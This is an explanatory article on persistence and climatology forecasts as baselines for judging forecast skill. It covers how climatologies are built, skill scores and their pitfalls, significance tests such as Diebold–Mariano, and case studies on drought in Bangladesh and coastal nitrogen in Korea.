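# Persistence and climatology as baselines for judging forecasts, and why combining them can beat either

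## What are persistence and climatology forecasts?

Persistence and climatology are the two simplest ways of forecasting a quantity that varies over time, such as temperature, river flow or the demand for electricity. A persistence forecast assumes that the present value will continue. A climatology forecast predicts the long-run average of past values, usually for the same time of year. Both terms come from meteorology, though economists and business planners use the same ideas under other names.

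Persistence and climatology forecasts are both naive forecasts, meaning that a simple fixed rule produces them from past observations, with no model of causes. A forecaster using persistence can predict that tomorrow will be as warm as today without knowing why today is warm. According to the Glossary of Meteorology's *Climatological forecast* entry, a climatology forecast is based only on a region's climate statistics and ignores what current conditions imply.

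Forecasters use them mainly as baselines for judging other methods. Both take almost no effort to make, so a method that cannot beat them has shown no skill. Skill scores express this comparison as a number. Murphy (1992) observed in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* that meteorologists usually choose either climatology or persistence as the naive method. Many forecasts fail this test. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of the textbook *Demand Forecasting for Executives and Professionals*, cites a 2014 study by Morlidge in which half of the forecasts, across several businesses, were no better than assuming no change.

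### One warm day

In an imaginary town, the normal temperature for today's date is 15 °C. Daily temperatures at this time of year have a standard deviation of 4 °C, roughly how far a typical day strays from normal. Today the temperature is 21 °C, so persistence forecasts 21 °C for tomorrow, while climatology forecasts 15 °C.

The time between issuing a forecast and the moment it is about is the lead time. Neither forecast pays any attention to it here: for tomorrow, for three days ahead and for a week ahead, persistence gives 21 and climatology gives 15. (The normal itself drifts a little over a week, which the example ignores.)

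An anomaly is an observed value minus the normal for its date. Today's anomaly is +6 °C, or one and a half standard deviations. If temperatures in the town follow a bell curve, about one day in fifteen is this warm or warmer.

Forecasters usually compare forecasts over many days by their mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared differences between each forecast and what happened. The square root of the MSE, called the root mean squared error (RMSE), is easier to interpret for temperature forecasts because it is in degrees. *Forecast verification*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization's working group on the subject, gives an example of ten daily temperature forecasts with errors of 6, 2, −3, 2, 4, 3, 1, −2, −4 and −1 °C. The squared errors add up to 100, of which the first day contributes 36, so the MSE is 10 and the RMSE is about 3.2 °C. Because squaring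 gives large errors extra weight, a method that avoids them can score well even if it is seldom exactly right.

The climatology forecast for the imaginary town is 15 °C every day. Its error each day is the size of that day's anomaly, so its RMSE is the standard deviation, 4 °C, and its MSE is 16 °C². Both are the same at every lead time.

The error of persistence depends on how long anomalies last. The Glossary of Meteorology's *Persistence tendency* entry notes that successive values of most weather elements are positively correlated. Autocorrelation, written r, is the correlation between anomalies one lead time apart. It is calculated by multiplying each day's anomaly by the anomaly a fixed number of days later, averaging the products over many pairs and dividing by the variance (the standard deviation squared, here 16). An r of 1 would mean that anomalies carry on unchanged, and an r of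 0 that today's anomaly has no straight-line relationship with the later one. In the town r is 0.7 at one day, 0.35 at three days and 0.1 at seven, so a warm day makes a warm tomorrow quite likely but is little guide to the weather a week later.

### What it is that persists

"Things will stay as they are" can mean more than one thing. Raw persistence carries the latest value forward, so that the forecast for L days ahead is simply

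$$\hat{x}_{t+L} = x_t .$$

Anomaly persistence carries forward the departure from normal and adds it to the normal for the target date:

$$\hat{x}_{t+L} = C_{t+L} + (x_t - C_t),$$

where C is the normal. Over a few days the two hardly differ. Over a month in spring they do. If the town's normal rises from 15 °C to 18 °C in thirty days, raw persistence still gives 21 °C, while anomaly persistence gives 24 °C. Forecasters who look several weeks ahead accordingly work with anomalies. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), a study of machine-learning forecasts at that range, includes a simple statistical baseline that looks up one climatology for the starting week and another for the target week, and moves the anomaly (shrunk by a fitted factor) from the first to the second.

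Business forecasters also use the seasonal naive forecast, a variant of persistence that repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. *Low-hanging fruit* gives two examples: next January's sales will equal last January's, and next Wednesday's will equal last Wednesday's. Ordinary persistence would lag behind a strong seasonal pattern because it always repeats the previous month's value.

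The seasonal naive forecast is both a form of persistence and a climatology made from a single year, so it includes all of that year's noise. If the imaginary town's anomalies in one year are unrelated to those in the next, last year's temperature on this date predicts this year's with an RMSE of √(16 + 16), or about 5.7 °C, compared with about 4.1 °C for a thirty-year average. A shop with two years of records and growing sales may still reasonably prefer last year's figure, because an average over older records would reflect a time when the shop sold less.

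Economists call raw persistence the no-change or random-walk forecast. In a random walk, each new value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step, so the latest value is the best available guess for every future date. Exchange rates are the classic case, and *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia research paper, calls the random walk the traditional benchmark for forecasting them. When forecasting next month's average rate, "the latest value" could mean last month's average or the rate on last month's final day. The paper treats both as no-change forecasts, but only the final day's rate follows from assuming that daily rates are a random walk.

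In *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026), a study of river-flow forecasts, persistence is the flow on the day before the forecast is issued, held constant over all lead times. The persistence baseline in *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for tropical cyclone track and intensity forecasts, keeps the storm's direction and speed of travel constant rather than its position. It also keeps the storm's intensity and structure constant.

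### Building a matched-period climatology

The simplest climatology is one average over every day of every year. For temperature in a place with seasons, that average is too low in summer and too high in winter. A matched-period climatology averages only values from the same part of the cycle in past years, such as the same month, the same week, or a span of days around the date. The forecaster has to choose which years to include and how wide the window should be.

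Climatologies are commonly averaged over thirty years. *EarthAlign* (2026), for instance, uses 1991–2020, the reference period of the World Meteorological Organization. A longer period makes the average steadier but includes more years from a cooler past climate. The period should exclude the years used to test the forecasts. *A comparison of stretched-grid and limited-area modelling for data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2025) averages 1985 to 2019, leaving out 2020 because the test period falls in that year.

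Thirty years of records contain only thirty values for 20 April. If the standard deviation is 4 °C, their average has an uncertainty of about 0.7 °C (4 divided by √30), enough to make 21 April look colder than 20 April by chance. Including neighbouring dates reduces this uncertainty. *EarthAlign* uses a window of two days either side, which gives 150 values. *TailWeather* (2026), a dataset of weather extremes, uses fifteen days either side, which gives about 930, but warns that pooling does not make consecutive days independent. In a town where r is 0.7 from one day to the next, 930 values hold far less information than 930 unrelated ones would. The window must also wrap around the end of the year, so that the normal for 3 January includes values from late December.

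A wide window flattens the seasons. Midsummer is, on average, the warmest date in its window, so including the other dates makes its normal too low. For a yearly cycle shaped like a sine wave that swings 10 °C either side of its mean, a plain 31-day window lowers the midsummer normal by about 0.1 °C, a 61-day window by about 0.5 °C and a 120-day window by about 1.7 °C. *The Climatological Renewable Energy Deviation Index (CREDI)* (2023) compared windows on real data for solar power. A 10-day window left fluctuations that had no physical reason to recur each year, while 90- and 120-day windows smoothed the yearly cycle too much. Windows of 20 to 60 days were adequate.

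What remains is the averaging. *OceanTensorCube and ST-MMT* (2026), a forecasting system for a disease of farmed seaweed, gives a formula for nitrogen levels at coastal stations that serves for any quantity:

$$C(d) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \operatorname{mean}\{\,x(t) : \operatorname{year}(t) = y,\ |\operatorname{day}(t) - d| \le 15\,\}$$

Here 𝒴 is the set of years, |𝒴| is their number, and d is the day of the year. The formula averages within each year first and then across years. This order makes no difference for daily temperatures, but it matters for stations that sample water only occasionally, because if all the samples were averaged together, a year with five samples in the window would count five times as much as a year with one.

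### What the matching is worth

An early benchmark for machine-learning weather forecasts shows how much the season matters. Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020), in *WeatherBench*, built two climatologies from the years 1979 to 2016, one a single average over all dates and the other a separate average for each of the 52 calendar weeks. They scored both on 2017 and 2018, beside raw persistence at lead times of three and five days. Their main test variable was 500 hPa geopotential, which is proportional to the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, some 5.5 km up, and which traces the large highs and lows. The RMSEs, averaged over the globe, were:

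| Forecast | 500 hPa geopotential (m²/s²) | Temperature at about 1.5 km (K) | Temperature at 2 m (K) | Six-hour precipitation (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-year average | 1075 | 5.51 | 6.07 | 2.36 |
| Weekly average | 816 | 3.50 | 3.19 | 2.32 |
| Persistence, 3 days | 936 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 3.23 |
| Persistence, 5 days | 1033 | 4.56 | 3.27 | 3.24 |

For geopotential, persistence beats the all-year average at both lead times and loses to the weekly average at both, so how good it looks depends on which climatology it is compared with. Using weekly instead of all-year averages cuts the error in near-surface temperature almost in half. It barely reduces the error for precipitation, presumably because the time of year gives little indication of whether rain will fall in a given six hours.

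Weekly averages jump at the end of each week and mix day with night, and later benchmarks have refined them. In *WeatherBench 2*, Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) compute a normal for every place, day of the year and time of day from 1990–2019 data in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a forecast model. They use a 61-day window whose weights fall linearly from the central date to zero at the edges. This keeps much of the smoothness of a wide window but flattens the seasonal cycle less. On the sine-wave cycle above, it lowers the midsummer normal by about 0.2 °C, compared with 0.5 °C for equal weights. They acknowledge that the smoothing reduces the seasonal swing and that thirty years of data contain some climate drift, which they do not correct for.

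This method is still in use. WeatherBench 2's *Command line scripts* page lists the 61-day window and the years 1990 to 2019 as default settings, and defines persistence as the state of the atmosphere when the forecast starts. WeatherBench still maintains the benchmark, on newer evaluation software, and *Smoothness Errors in Dynamics Models and How to Avoid Them* (2026) follows the same steps. Other groups vary the details. For example, *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) keeps the thirty years but narrows the window to 31 days, again giving days less weight the further they are from the centre.

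Climatology is usually calculated somewhat differently for forecasts several weeks ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a competition for such forecasts, the AI Weather Quest. According to its *Evaluation System* page, the competition's climatology uses 100 observations, taken from five dates in each of twenty past years. The dates are two days apart and run from four days before the target date to four days after. Because entrants submit probabilities, the organisers use these observations to find the ranges of values that divide past outcomes into equal fifths.

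*AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which describes a data-driven model for the same range, computes the observed climatology from the same nine-day span in the twenty preceding years. It computes a second climatology from the model's own forecasts for those past dates, with 1,000 forecasts for each target date. Observed anomalies are departures from the observed climatology, and forecast anomalies are departures from the model's climatology. If the model always runs a degree too warm, the extra degree is in both its forecast and its climatology, so the subtraction removes it.

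## How is skill measured against a naive forecast?

A skill score measures how much of the gap between a reference forecast (the baseline) and a perfect forecast a method has closed. The general formula is

$$SS = \frac{A_f - A_{ref}}{A_{perf} - A_{ref}}$$

where A is a measure of accuracy, taken in turn for the forecast being judged, the reference and a perfect forecast. If the reference is right about rain on 70% of days and a model on 85%, the model has gained 15 of the 30 available points, and its skill is 0.5. A perfect forecast has an MSE of zero, so for squared errors the formula becomes

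$$SS = 1 - \frac{MSE_f}{MSE_{ref}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, one as accurate as the reference scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. The comparison is fair only if both forecasts cover the same cases. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for weather forecasters, includes this condition in its definition.

In the imaginary town, climatology has an MSE of 16 at one day ahead. Persistence has an MSE of 9.6, which follows from the one-day autocorrelation of 0.7, so its skill against climatology is 0.40. If a weather model has an MSE of 7.2, its skill is 1 − 7.2/16 = 0.55 against climatology and 1 − 7.2/9.6 = 0.25 against persistence. Persistence's MSE is 60% of climatology's and the model's is 75% of persistence's, so the model's is 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% of climatology's, which gives the skill of 0.55.

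Persistence needs no model, so 0.25 is the better measure of what the model added. A forecast must beat the baseline to count as skilful, but it can also be much worse than the baseline. A model that is always 10 °C too warm has an MSE of 100 and a skill of −5.25 against climatology. According to *Forecast verification*, the upper limit of a skill score is always 1, while the lower limit depends on the measure and the reference. In the rain example the lower limit is −2.3, for a forecast that is never right, and with MSE there is no lower limit.

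A forecast with negative skill can still be informative. A model that is exactly 5 °C too warm every day has a skill of −0.56 against climatology, but subtracting 5 °C from each forecast makes it perfect.

Hydrologists call the same score the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (2026) describes as MSE skill measured against the mean of the observations. That mean usually comes from the test period itself, so nobody could have issued it as a forecast, and it is slightly harder to beat than a climatology built from earlier years.

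Wheatcroft (2019) argues in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* that a perfect score is often out of reach, so a skill of 0.55 does not necessarily mean 55% of what a forecaster could achieve. Measurements of today's weather contain errors, and in a chaotic system those errors grow, so even a flawless model would make some wrong forecasts. A score of 0.55 could be close to the best achievable score or far below it, and the formula doesn't show which.

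### Why a good correlation is not enough

The correlation c between forecasts and what then happened is a popular measure of quality, but it ignores two kinds of error. In 1988 the meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out how they enter the skill score, and climpred's *msess murphy*, a function in a software package for checking climate predictions, still uses the result. Write s_f and s_o for the standard deviations of the forecasts and the observations, and f̄ and ō for their means. The MSE is then

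$$MSE = (\bar f - \bar o)^2 + s_f^2 + s_o^2 - 2\,c\,s_f s_o$$

If the reference is the mean of the observations, its MSE is s_o². Dividing by s_o², subtracting from 1 and completing the square gives

$$SS = c^2 - \left(c - \frac{s_f}{s_o}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar f - \bar o}{s_o}\right)^2$$

The squared correlation is the most skill the forecasts could have, reached only when the other two terms are zero. The middle term lowers the skill of forecasts whose swings are the wrong size. The right size is c times that of the real swings, so a forecaster who is often wrong should stay closer to the mean. The last term lowers skill for a constant error. In the town, forecasts that are on average 1 °C too warm lose (1/4)², or about 0.06, in skill.

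Persistence repeats observed temperatures, so its forecasts vary as much as the real temperatures do. With c equal to 0.7, its skill is 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40, as found above. If the weather model's forecasts also vary that much and have no constant error, its skill of 0.55 implies a c of 0.775. Moving every forecast 22.5% of the way towards normal would then raise its skill to 0.60 and cut its MSE from 7.2 to 6.4, with no new information about the weather.

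By the same arithmetic, any forecast whose swings are as large as the observed ones has a skill of 2c − 1, which is positive only if c is above 0.5. The World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* includes this warning and asks forecasting centres to publish all three terms at each point on the map.

Real forecasts lose skill this way. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, examined a small sample of pressure-pattern forecasts made one to ten days ahead. After about four days, actual skill fell well below the squared correlation, mainly because the model kept forecasting highs and lows whose positions it could no longer predict. They measured skill against a historical climatology, which adds a fourth term for the difference between the historical mean and the mean of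 the test period. Barnston, Tippett and colleagues (2017), in *Deterministic skill of ENSO predictions from the North American Multimodel Ensemble*, found similar errors in forecasts of the Pacific sea temperatures used to track El Niño. Some of their eight models predicted swings that were too large when the forecast crossed the northern spring, which makes El Niño hard to predict.

### Squares, roots and averages

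A skill score can also use the RMSE. The conversion is 1 − √(1 − SS), so the model's 0.55 against climatology becomes 0.33, and its 0.25 against persistence becomes 0.13. Both versions rank forecasts in the same order on the same data, but a reader who doesn't know which one a report uses can misjudge a gain by nearly a factor of two. Wheatcroft finds skill easiest to interpret with the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors. If the reference's MAE is 4 °C and the model's is 3 °C, the skill is 0.25 because the model's average error is a quarter smaller.

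Combining scores over several months or places causes another problem. Suppose the reference has an MSE of 16 and the model 8 in a stormy month, and the reference has 1 and the model 3 in a calm month. The monthly skills are 0.5 and −2, which average −0.75. Adding up the errors first gives 1 − 11/17, or 0.35. The calm month dominates the first calculation only because its reference error is small. The World Meteorological Organization's standard therefore sums errors over a region before dividing. *EnergyBench* (2026), a benchmark for European electricity markets, does the same over the days within each series.

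Errors in different units, such as prices and megawatts of wind power, cannot be summed. Benchmarks that cover both have to average the ratios of the model's error to the baseline's, and the choice of average matters. A model that halves the baseline's error on one task and doubles it on another has ratios of 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which makes the model look worse than the baseline. Swapping the two also gives 1.25, which makes the baseline look worse than the model. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark of time-series forecasting, therefore uses the geometric mean, which is 1 here and ranks models the same way whatever the baseline. It also limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, so that one extreme result cannot decide the ranking.

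Wheatcroft shows that even a single ratio is biased in small samples. Take two forecasts that are equally good, with independent bell-curve errors. The true skill of one against the other is 0, but the expected skill score from N cases is

$$E[SS] = 1 - \frac{N}{N-2}$$

which is −0.25 for ten cases and about −0.02 for a hundred. The reference's MSE is sometimes small by luck, and dividing by a small number does more damage than dividing by a large one does good. Averaging a hundred scores of ten days each leaves the bias at −0.25, whereas pooling the thousand days cuts it to −0.002. Wheatcroft would rather drop the ratio and report the plain difference between the two errors, which has no such bias. That works within one town, but it leaves out the context that makes a skill score useful in the first place: an improvement of 2 °C² means much more where the baseline's MSE is 4 than where it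 is 40.

### MASE and Theil's U

Business forecasters and economists more often report the ratio itself. Theil's U, named after the econometrician Henri Theil, is in its most common form the forecast's RMSE divided by that of a no-change forecast. A value below 1 beats persistence. For the town's weather model U is 2.68/3.10, or 0.87, and 1 − U² gives back the MSE skill of 0.25. (Theil also defined another U, which always lies between 0 and 1 and involves no naive forecast, so a report should state which one it uses.)

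Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in 2005. It divides the forecast's MAE by the MAE that a naive forecast would have had on the earlier data used to build the model:

$$MASE = \frac{\operatorname{mean}|e_t|}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t - y_{t-m}|}$$

Here e_t are the forecast's errors, y_1 to y_n are the earlier observations, and m is the length of the cycle. With m = 1 the naive forecast is persistence, and with m = 12 on monthly data it is the seasonal naive forecast. MASE has no units and avoids the problems percentage errors have with values near zero.

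MASE divides a model's error by the naive forecast's error over a different period, so a MASE below 1 does not prove that the model beat the naive forecast. Suppose a shop's weekly sales used to change by 20 units on average, and a model now misses by 15. Its MASE is 0.75. If sales now change by only 10 units a week, persistence has a MASE of 0.5 and is the better forecast. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the model's MASE by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE on the same test windows.

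### Telling a gain from luck

The town's model has a skill of 0.25 against persistence, but over one season that could be chance. The usual check starts by subtracting the model's squared error from persistence's on each day, so a positive difference means the model did better that day. Taking the difference removes the variation the forecasts share, such as the large errors both make when a cold front arrives suddenly.

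The Diebold–Mariano test, published by two economists in 1995, divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{LR}/N}}, \qquad \sigma^2_{LR} = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma_k$$

where γ₀ is the variance of the daily differences and γ_k is their covariance k days apart. In a large sample, equally good forecasts produce a value beyond ±1.96 only about one time in twenty. Suppose the town has 90 days of forecasts, the average difference is 9.6 − 7.2 = 2.4, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 12. If the days were unrelated, DM would be 1.9. If differences on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1.6 times as large and DM falls to 1.5. Either way, a season is too short to rule out luck.

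Some correlation is unavoidable at longer leads, because three-day forecasts issued on successive days share two days of unforeseen weather. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, allows for this by including covariances up to one step less than the lead time h. It also applies a small-sample correction, multiplying DM by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/N}{N}}$$

At a lead of three steps, this factor is 0.97 for 72 forecasts and 0.87 for 20. The correction does not fix every problem with the test. *ForeComp* (2026), which describes a software package for such tests, reports simulations in which the traditional version finds differences too often in short samples. The result can also depend on how many covariances the analyst includes. The package includes methods that account for uncertainty in the variance estimate.

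A statistically insignificant difference does not show that two forecasts are equally good. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared two sets of neural networks with persistence on 966 days of the S&P 500 share index. Persistence had the smaller error in both comparisons, with DM values of 1.35 and 1.15 in its favour. The paper concludes that the test period was too short to show a meaningful difference, not that the networks matched persistence.

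Block resampling is an alternative that needs no formula for the variance. The analyst draws blocks of consecutive days at random, with replacement, until they make up a new record as long as the original, and recomputes the comparison. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give a 95% confidence interval. Blocks keep neighbouring days together, and using the same blocks for both forecasts keeps the comparison paired. Wheatcroft recommends resampling the differences in score, because the bias in the skill score makes the reference forecast look superior too often.

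Resampling the test data doesn't capture another source of chance variation. A neural network trained twice on the same data, from different random starting values, gives different forecasts. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) draws 10,000 resamples to compare models on two benchmarks, but notes that its intervals exclude this variation because it trained each full-scale model only once.

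### Drought forecasts in Bangladesh

Ahnaf and Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence*, covered both sources of luck. They forecast a drought index for the eight divisions of Bangladesh. The index is rainfall minus the water that could have evaporated, summed over the last 3, 6 or 12 months and expressed in standard deviations from normal for that time of year. A month with a value of −1 or below counts as a drought month. Successive values of the 12-month index share eleven months of data, so persistence is hard to beat. Its one-month autocorrelation is 0.93, compared with 0.64 for the 3-month index.

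Ahnaf and Sarkar trained XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, and four kinds of neural network on data up to 2018. They tested them on 2019 to 2024, a total of 576 monthly values across the eight divisions. The networks learned to predict the change from the latest value, so that they could not score well by copying it. Every model was trained five times from different random starts, at first to forecast one month ahead. The authors then extended XGBoost and one network per index, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, to two and three months. To calculate the intervals, they resampled the 72 test months in blocks of twelve, keeping all the divisions together.

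Their measure of accuracy is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. The table gives averages over the five runs, with the network chosen for each index:

| Index and lead | Model | Accuracy | Accuracy of persistence | Skill against persistence (95% interval) | Drought months caught: model, persistence, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-month, 1 month ahead | Network | 0.595 | 0.315 | 0.408 (0.34 to 0.47) | 42, 66, 119 |
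| 6-month, 1 month ahead | Network | 0.717 | 0.565 | 0.350 (0.26 to 0.46) | 111, 120, 156 |
| 12-month, 1 month ahead | Network | 0.872 | 0.850 | 0.148 (−0.04 to 0.30) | 165, 174, 204 |
| 3-month, 3 months ahead | Network | −0.283 | −0.989 | 0.355 (0.21 to 0.47) | 0.2, 22, 119 |
| 3-month, 3 months ahead | XGBoost | −0.115 | −0.989 | 0.439 (0.35 to 0.53) | 0, 22, 119 |
| 6-month, 3 months ahead | Network | 0.152 | −0.340 | 0.367 (0.19 to 0.50) | 56, 70, 156 |
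| 12-month, 3 months ahead | Network | 0.393 | 0.462 | −0.129 (−1.16 to 0.26) | 96, 146, 204 |

One month ahead on the 12-month index, the network removed only about 15% of persistence's squared error, though its accuracy of 0.872 looks like the best result if persistence's 0.850 is ignored. The interval for that reduction includes zero. The Diebold–Mariano test is more favourable, with a p-value of 0.006, but it applies to the average of the five runs' forecasts, and only two of the five runs pass it alone. Skill is calculated by dividing by persistence's error, which is so small here that any difference in accuracy between runs is multiplied by 6.65. Three months ahead, the skill of single runs ranged from −0.70 to +0.17, so a researcher who trained the network once could have reported either a success or a failure.

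XGBoost achieved the study's highest skill when forecasting the 3-month index three months ahead, yet it detected none of the 119 drought months. Four of its five runs never forecast a drought, and the fifth did so once, wrongly. Its gain over persistence was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but it came from the weakness of persistence at that lead. A 3-month total shares no months with the total three months later, and persistence had an accuracy of −0.989, almost exactly what Murphy's formula gives (2 × 0 − 1) when forecasts vary as much as the observations but are uncorrelated with them. Ahnaf and Sarkar calculate that always forecasting the test-period mean would have achieved a skill of 0.497, higher than any of their models.

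The same formula explains the missing warnings. When the correlation is low, the forecasts with the smallest squared error stay close to the mean and seldom reach −1. Murphy (1996) cautioned in *General decompositions of MSE-based skill scores* that higher overall skill does not guarantee that a forecast is better in other respects. Persistence caught 22 of the droughts but raised 112 false alarms. About 16% of its warnings were right, while 21% of all months in the period were droughts, so its warnings were no better than guesses.

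The forecasts for the 6-month index are the most convincing. Three months ahead, the network's skill is 0.367, compared with 0.253 for a constant forecast. The network caught 56 droughts to persistence's 70, but raised only about 24 false alarms to persistence's 101. According to the paper, the number of past months this network reads was chosen partly by its scores on the test period, which inflates those scores. XGBoost had equal skill at this lead without that advantage.

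All of those scores use an index computed from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. When Ahnaf and Sarkar rescored the one-month forecasts for 2019 to 2022 against rain-gauge data, the network's skill on the 6-month index fell from 0.374 to 0.121.

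## When does persistence beat climatology, and when does it lose?

In the Bangladesh drought tests, persistence was hard to beat for one index and useless for another because the indices had different autocorrelations, r. Autocorrelation also determines whether persistence or climatology has the smaller error.

Let a_t be today's anomaly and a_{t+L} the anomaly on the target date, L days later. Suppose that anomalies average zero and have the same variance σ² all year. Climatology forecasts an anomaly of zero, so its error is simply a_{t+L}. Anomaly persistence forecasts a_t, and its squared error is

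$$(a_{t+L} - a_t)^2 = a_{t+L}^2 - 2\,a_t a_{t+L} + a_t^2$$

Averaged over many days, the first and last terms each come to σ², and the product a_t a_{t+L} comes to rσ² by the definition of r. The two errors are therefore

$$MSE_{clim} = \sigma^2, \qquad MSE_{pers} = 2\sigma^2(1 - r)$$

Persistence and climatology have equal mean squared errors when the autocorrelation r is 0.5. Persistence has the smaller error when r is higher, and climatology when it is lower. Murphy compares the two methods' errors in this way in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (1992), and notes that meteorologists had first described these conditions more than thirty years earlier, with little effect on practice.

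The imaginary town shows why the dividing line is r = 0.5. If temperatures there follow a bell curve, the average outcome lies a fraction r of the way from normal to today's value. With r at 0.7 one day ahead, tomorrow's temperature will average 19.2 °C, which is closer to persistence's forecast of 21 °C than to climatology's 15 °C. By the third day, the average outcome is closer to 15 °C than to 21 °C.

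| Lead time | r | Average outcome after today's 21 °C | Persistence MSE (°C²) | Climatology MSE (°C²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.7 | 19.2 °C | 9.6 | 16 |
| 3 days | 0.35 | 17.1 °C | 20.8 | 16 |
| 7 days | 0.1 | 15.6 °C | 28.8 | 16 |

(A forecast somewhere between 15 and 21 °C would do better than either, which is the idea behind combining them.)

The town's anomalies fade by roughly 30% a day, so r is about 0.49 at two days and the two methods almost tie. When anomalies fade at a steady rate, persistence beats climatology until they have shrunk by half. If r is 0.9 from one day to the next, that takes between six and seven days.

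If the variance changes with the season, so does the correlation persistence needs to beat climatology. When the standard deviation is σ₁ today and σ₂ on the target date, persistence wins only if r is above σ₁/(2σ₂). For a forecast from a variable season (σ₁ = 4 °C) into a calm one (σ₂ = 2.5 °C), r must be above 0.8. In the other direction, it must be above about 0.31.

### Why persistence error levels off

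As r falls to zero, persistence's MSE rises to 2σ² and its RMSE to √2 times climatology's, or 41% more. In the town, that is 5.7 °C against 4 °C. At such a lead, persistence is no better than forecasting the anomaly of a day picked at random. The forecast and the outcome vary independently around normal, so their variances add, while climatology's MSE includes only the variance of the outcome. Persistence's MSE can exceed 2σ² only if r is negative, as it may be for quantities that swing back and forth.

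In the WeatherBench scores given earlier, six-hour precipitation is close to this limit. Persistence's RMSE hardly changed between three days and five, and was about 1.4 times that of the weekly climatology. For near-surface temperature, persistence was slightly better than the weekly climatology at three days and slightly worse at five. The weekly climatology mixes day with night, which inflates its error for surface temperature, so a better climatology would overtake persistence at a shorter lead time.

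### Seas, seasons and rain

Monthly temperatures in the Netherlands show how much the comparison depends on place and season. Van den Dool and Nap (1981), in *An explanation of persistence in monthly mean temperatures in the Netherlands*, used records of at least 50 years from 15 stations. At De Bilt, an inland station, the correlation between one month's anomaly and the next peaked at about 0.4 at the end of winter and again at the end of summer. It was negligible between April and May and from October to December. By the formula above, persistence would have had 1.2 times climatology's MSE in the best months and 2 times in the worst. Off the Dutch coast, the correlation for water temperature was above 0.6 in most months, so persistence would usually have beaten climatology.

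Van den Dool and Nap explained the pattern on land near the North Sea. The sea holds its temperature anomalies for months, but it can pass them to the land only if the air stays in shallow, stable layers. From October to mid-January the water is much warmer than the air above it, which mixes the anomaly through a deep layer of air. From April to mid-July the land heats the incoming air from below, which also mixes it deeply. That leaves February to March and August to September for the sea to influence the land, which is roughly when the correlations peaked. The argument is qualitative, and they did not rule out other influences such as changing winds.

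For El Niño, persistence still beats climatology at 2 to 2.5 months but loses to it by about five. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (Patel, Arcomano and colleagues, 2024) compares its own model's 195 forecasts of the sea-temperature index that tracks El Niño with persistence, climatology and a set of physics-based models. The physics-based models' error reached climatology's after 2 to 2.5 months, when it was still higher than persistence's, so persistence was then more accurate than climatology. The paper's own model reached climatology's error at about five months but persistence's only at about 5.5, so by five months persistence was less accurate than climatology.

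They also looked at five-day rainfall totals over two parts of the tropical Pacific. In the east, the correlation between persistence forecasts and the outcome settled at about 0.5 and stayed there up to 19 days ahead, so persistence and climatology were close to a tie. In the west, the correlation was below 0.5 from the start and reached zero by day 10. The two regions lie in the same band of latitudes, but rainfall in the east has a component that changes much more slowly.

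### Nitrogen off the Korean coast

Laver, the seaweed sold as nori, loses its colour and value when the water has too little nitrogen. *OceanTensorCube and ST-MMT* describes a system that forecasts this bleaching a week ahead and needs the current nitrogen level to do so. The national monitoring network surveys the water only four times a year, and on 7 October 2026 the newest usable value was 132 days old. The system had been using the last survey's value as the current one, which is raw persistence, and nobody had tested that assumption.

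Its developers then did so, using 22,736 pairs of consecutive observations at 425 stations between 2011 and 2026. Persistence used the first value in each pair as its forecast of the second. Climatology used the 15-day station averages described earlier, leaving out the year being forecast and requiring data from at least three other years. The developers had decided in advance that climatology must cut the MAE by at least 20%, over at least 100 pairs.

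Climatology had a lower mean absolute error (MAE) than persistence at every gap between observations, by 26.1% to 35.7%. At gaps of 105 to 135 days, the MAE was 57.26 µg/L for climatology and 86.03 µg/L for persistence, a difference of 33.4%. Persistence's average error at those gaps was larger than the median nitrogen level of 76.57 µg/L.

The test favoured climatology in two ways. The climatology included years later than the one being forecast, which a real forecaster would not have had. The test also used raw persistence, which carries a spring value into autumn without adjusting for the season, although nitrogen is high in winter and low in summer. Anomaly persistence might have lost by less. If anomalies follow a bell curve and r is not negative, climatology can cut the MAE of anomaly persistence by at most 29% (1 − 1/√2). Most of climatology's advantage at the longer gap could come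 from anomalies fading over time, but the 33% cut exceeds this limit, which suggests that the change of season also played a part. The limit is only a rough guide because nitrogen levels are far from a bell curve. The developers have not yet measured whether climatological nitrogen values improve the bleaching forecasts, and have left the system's input unchanged.

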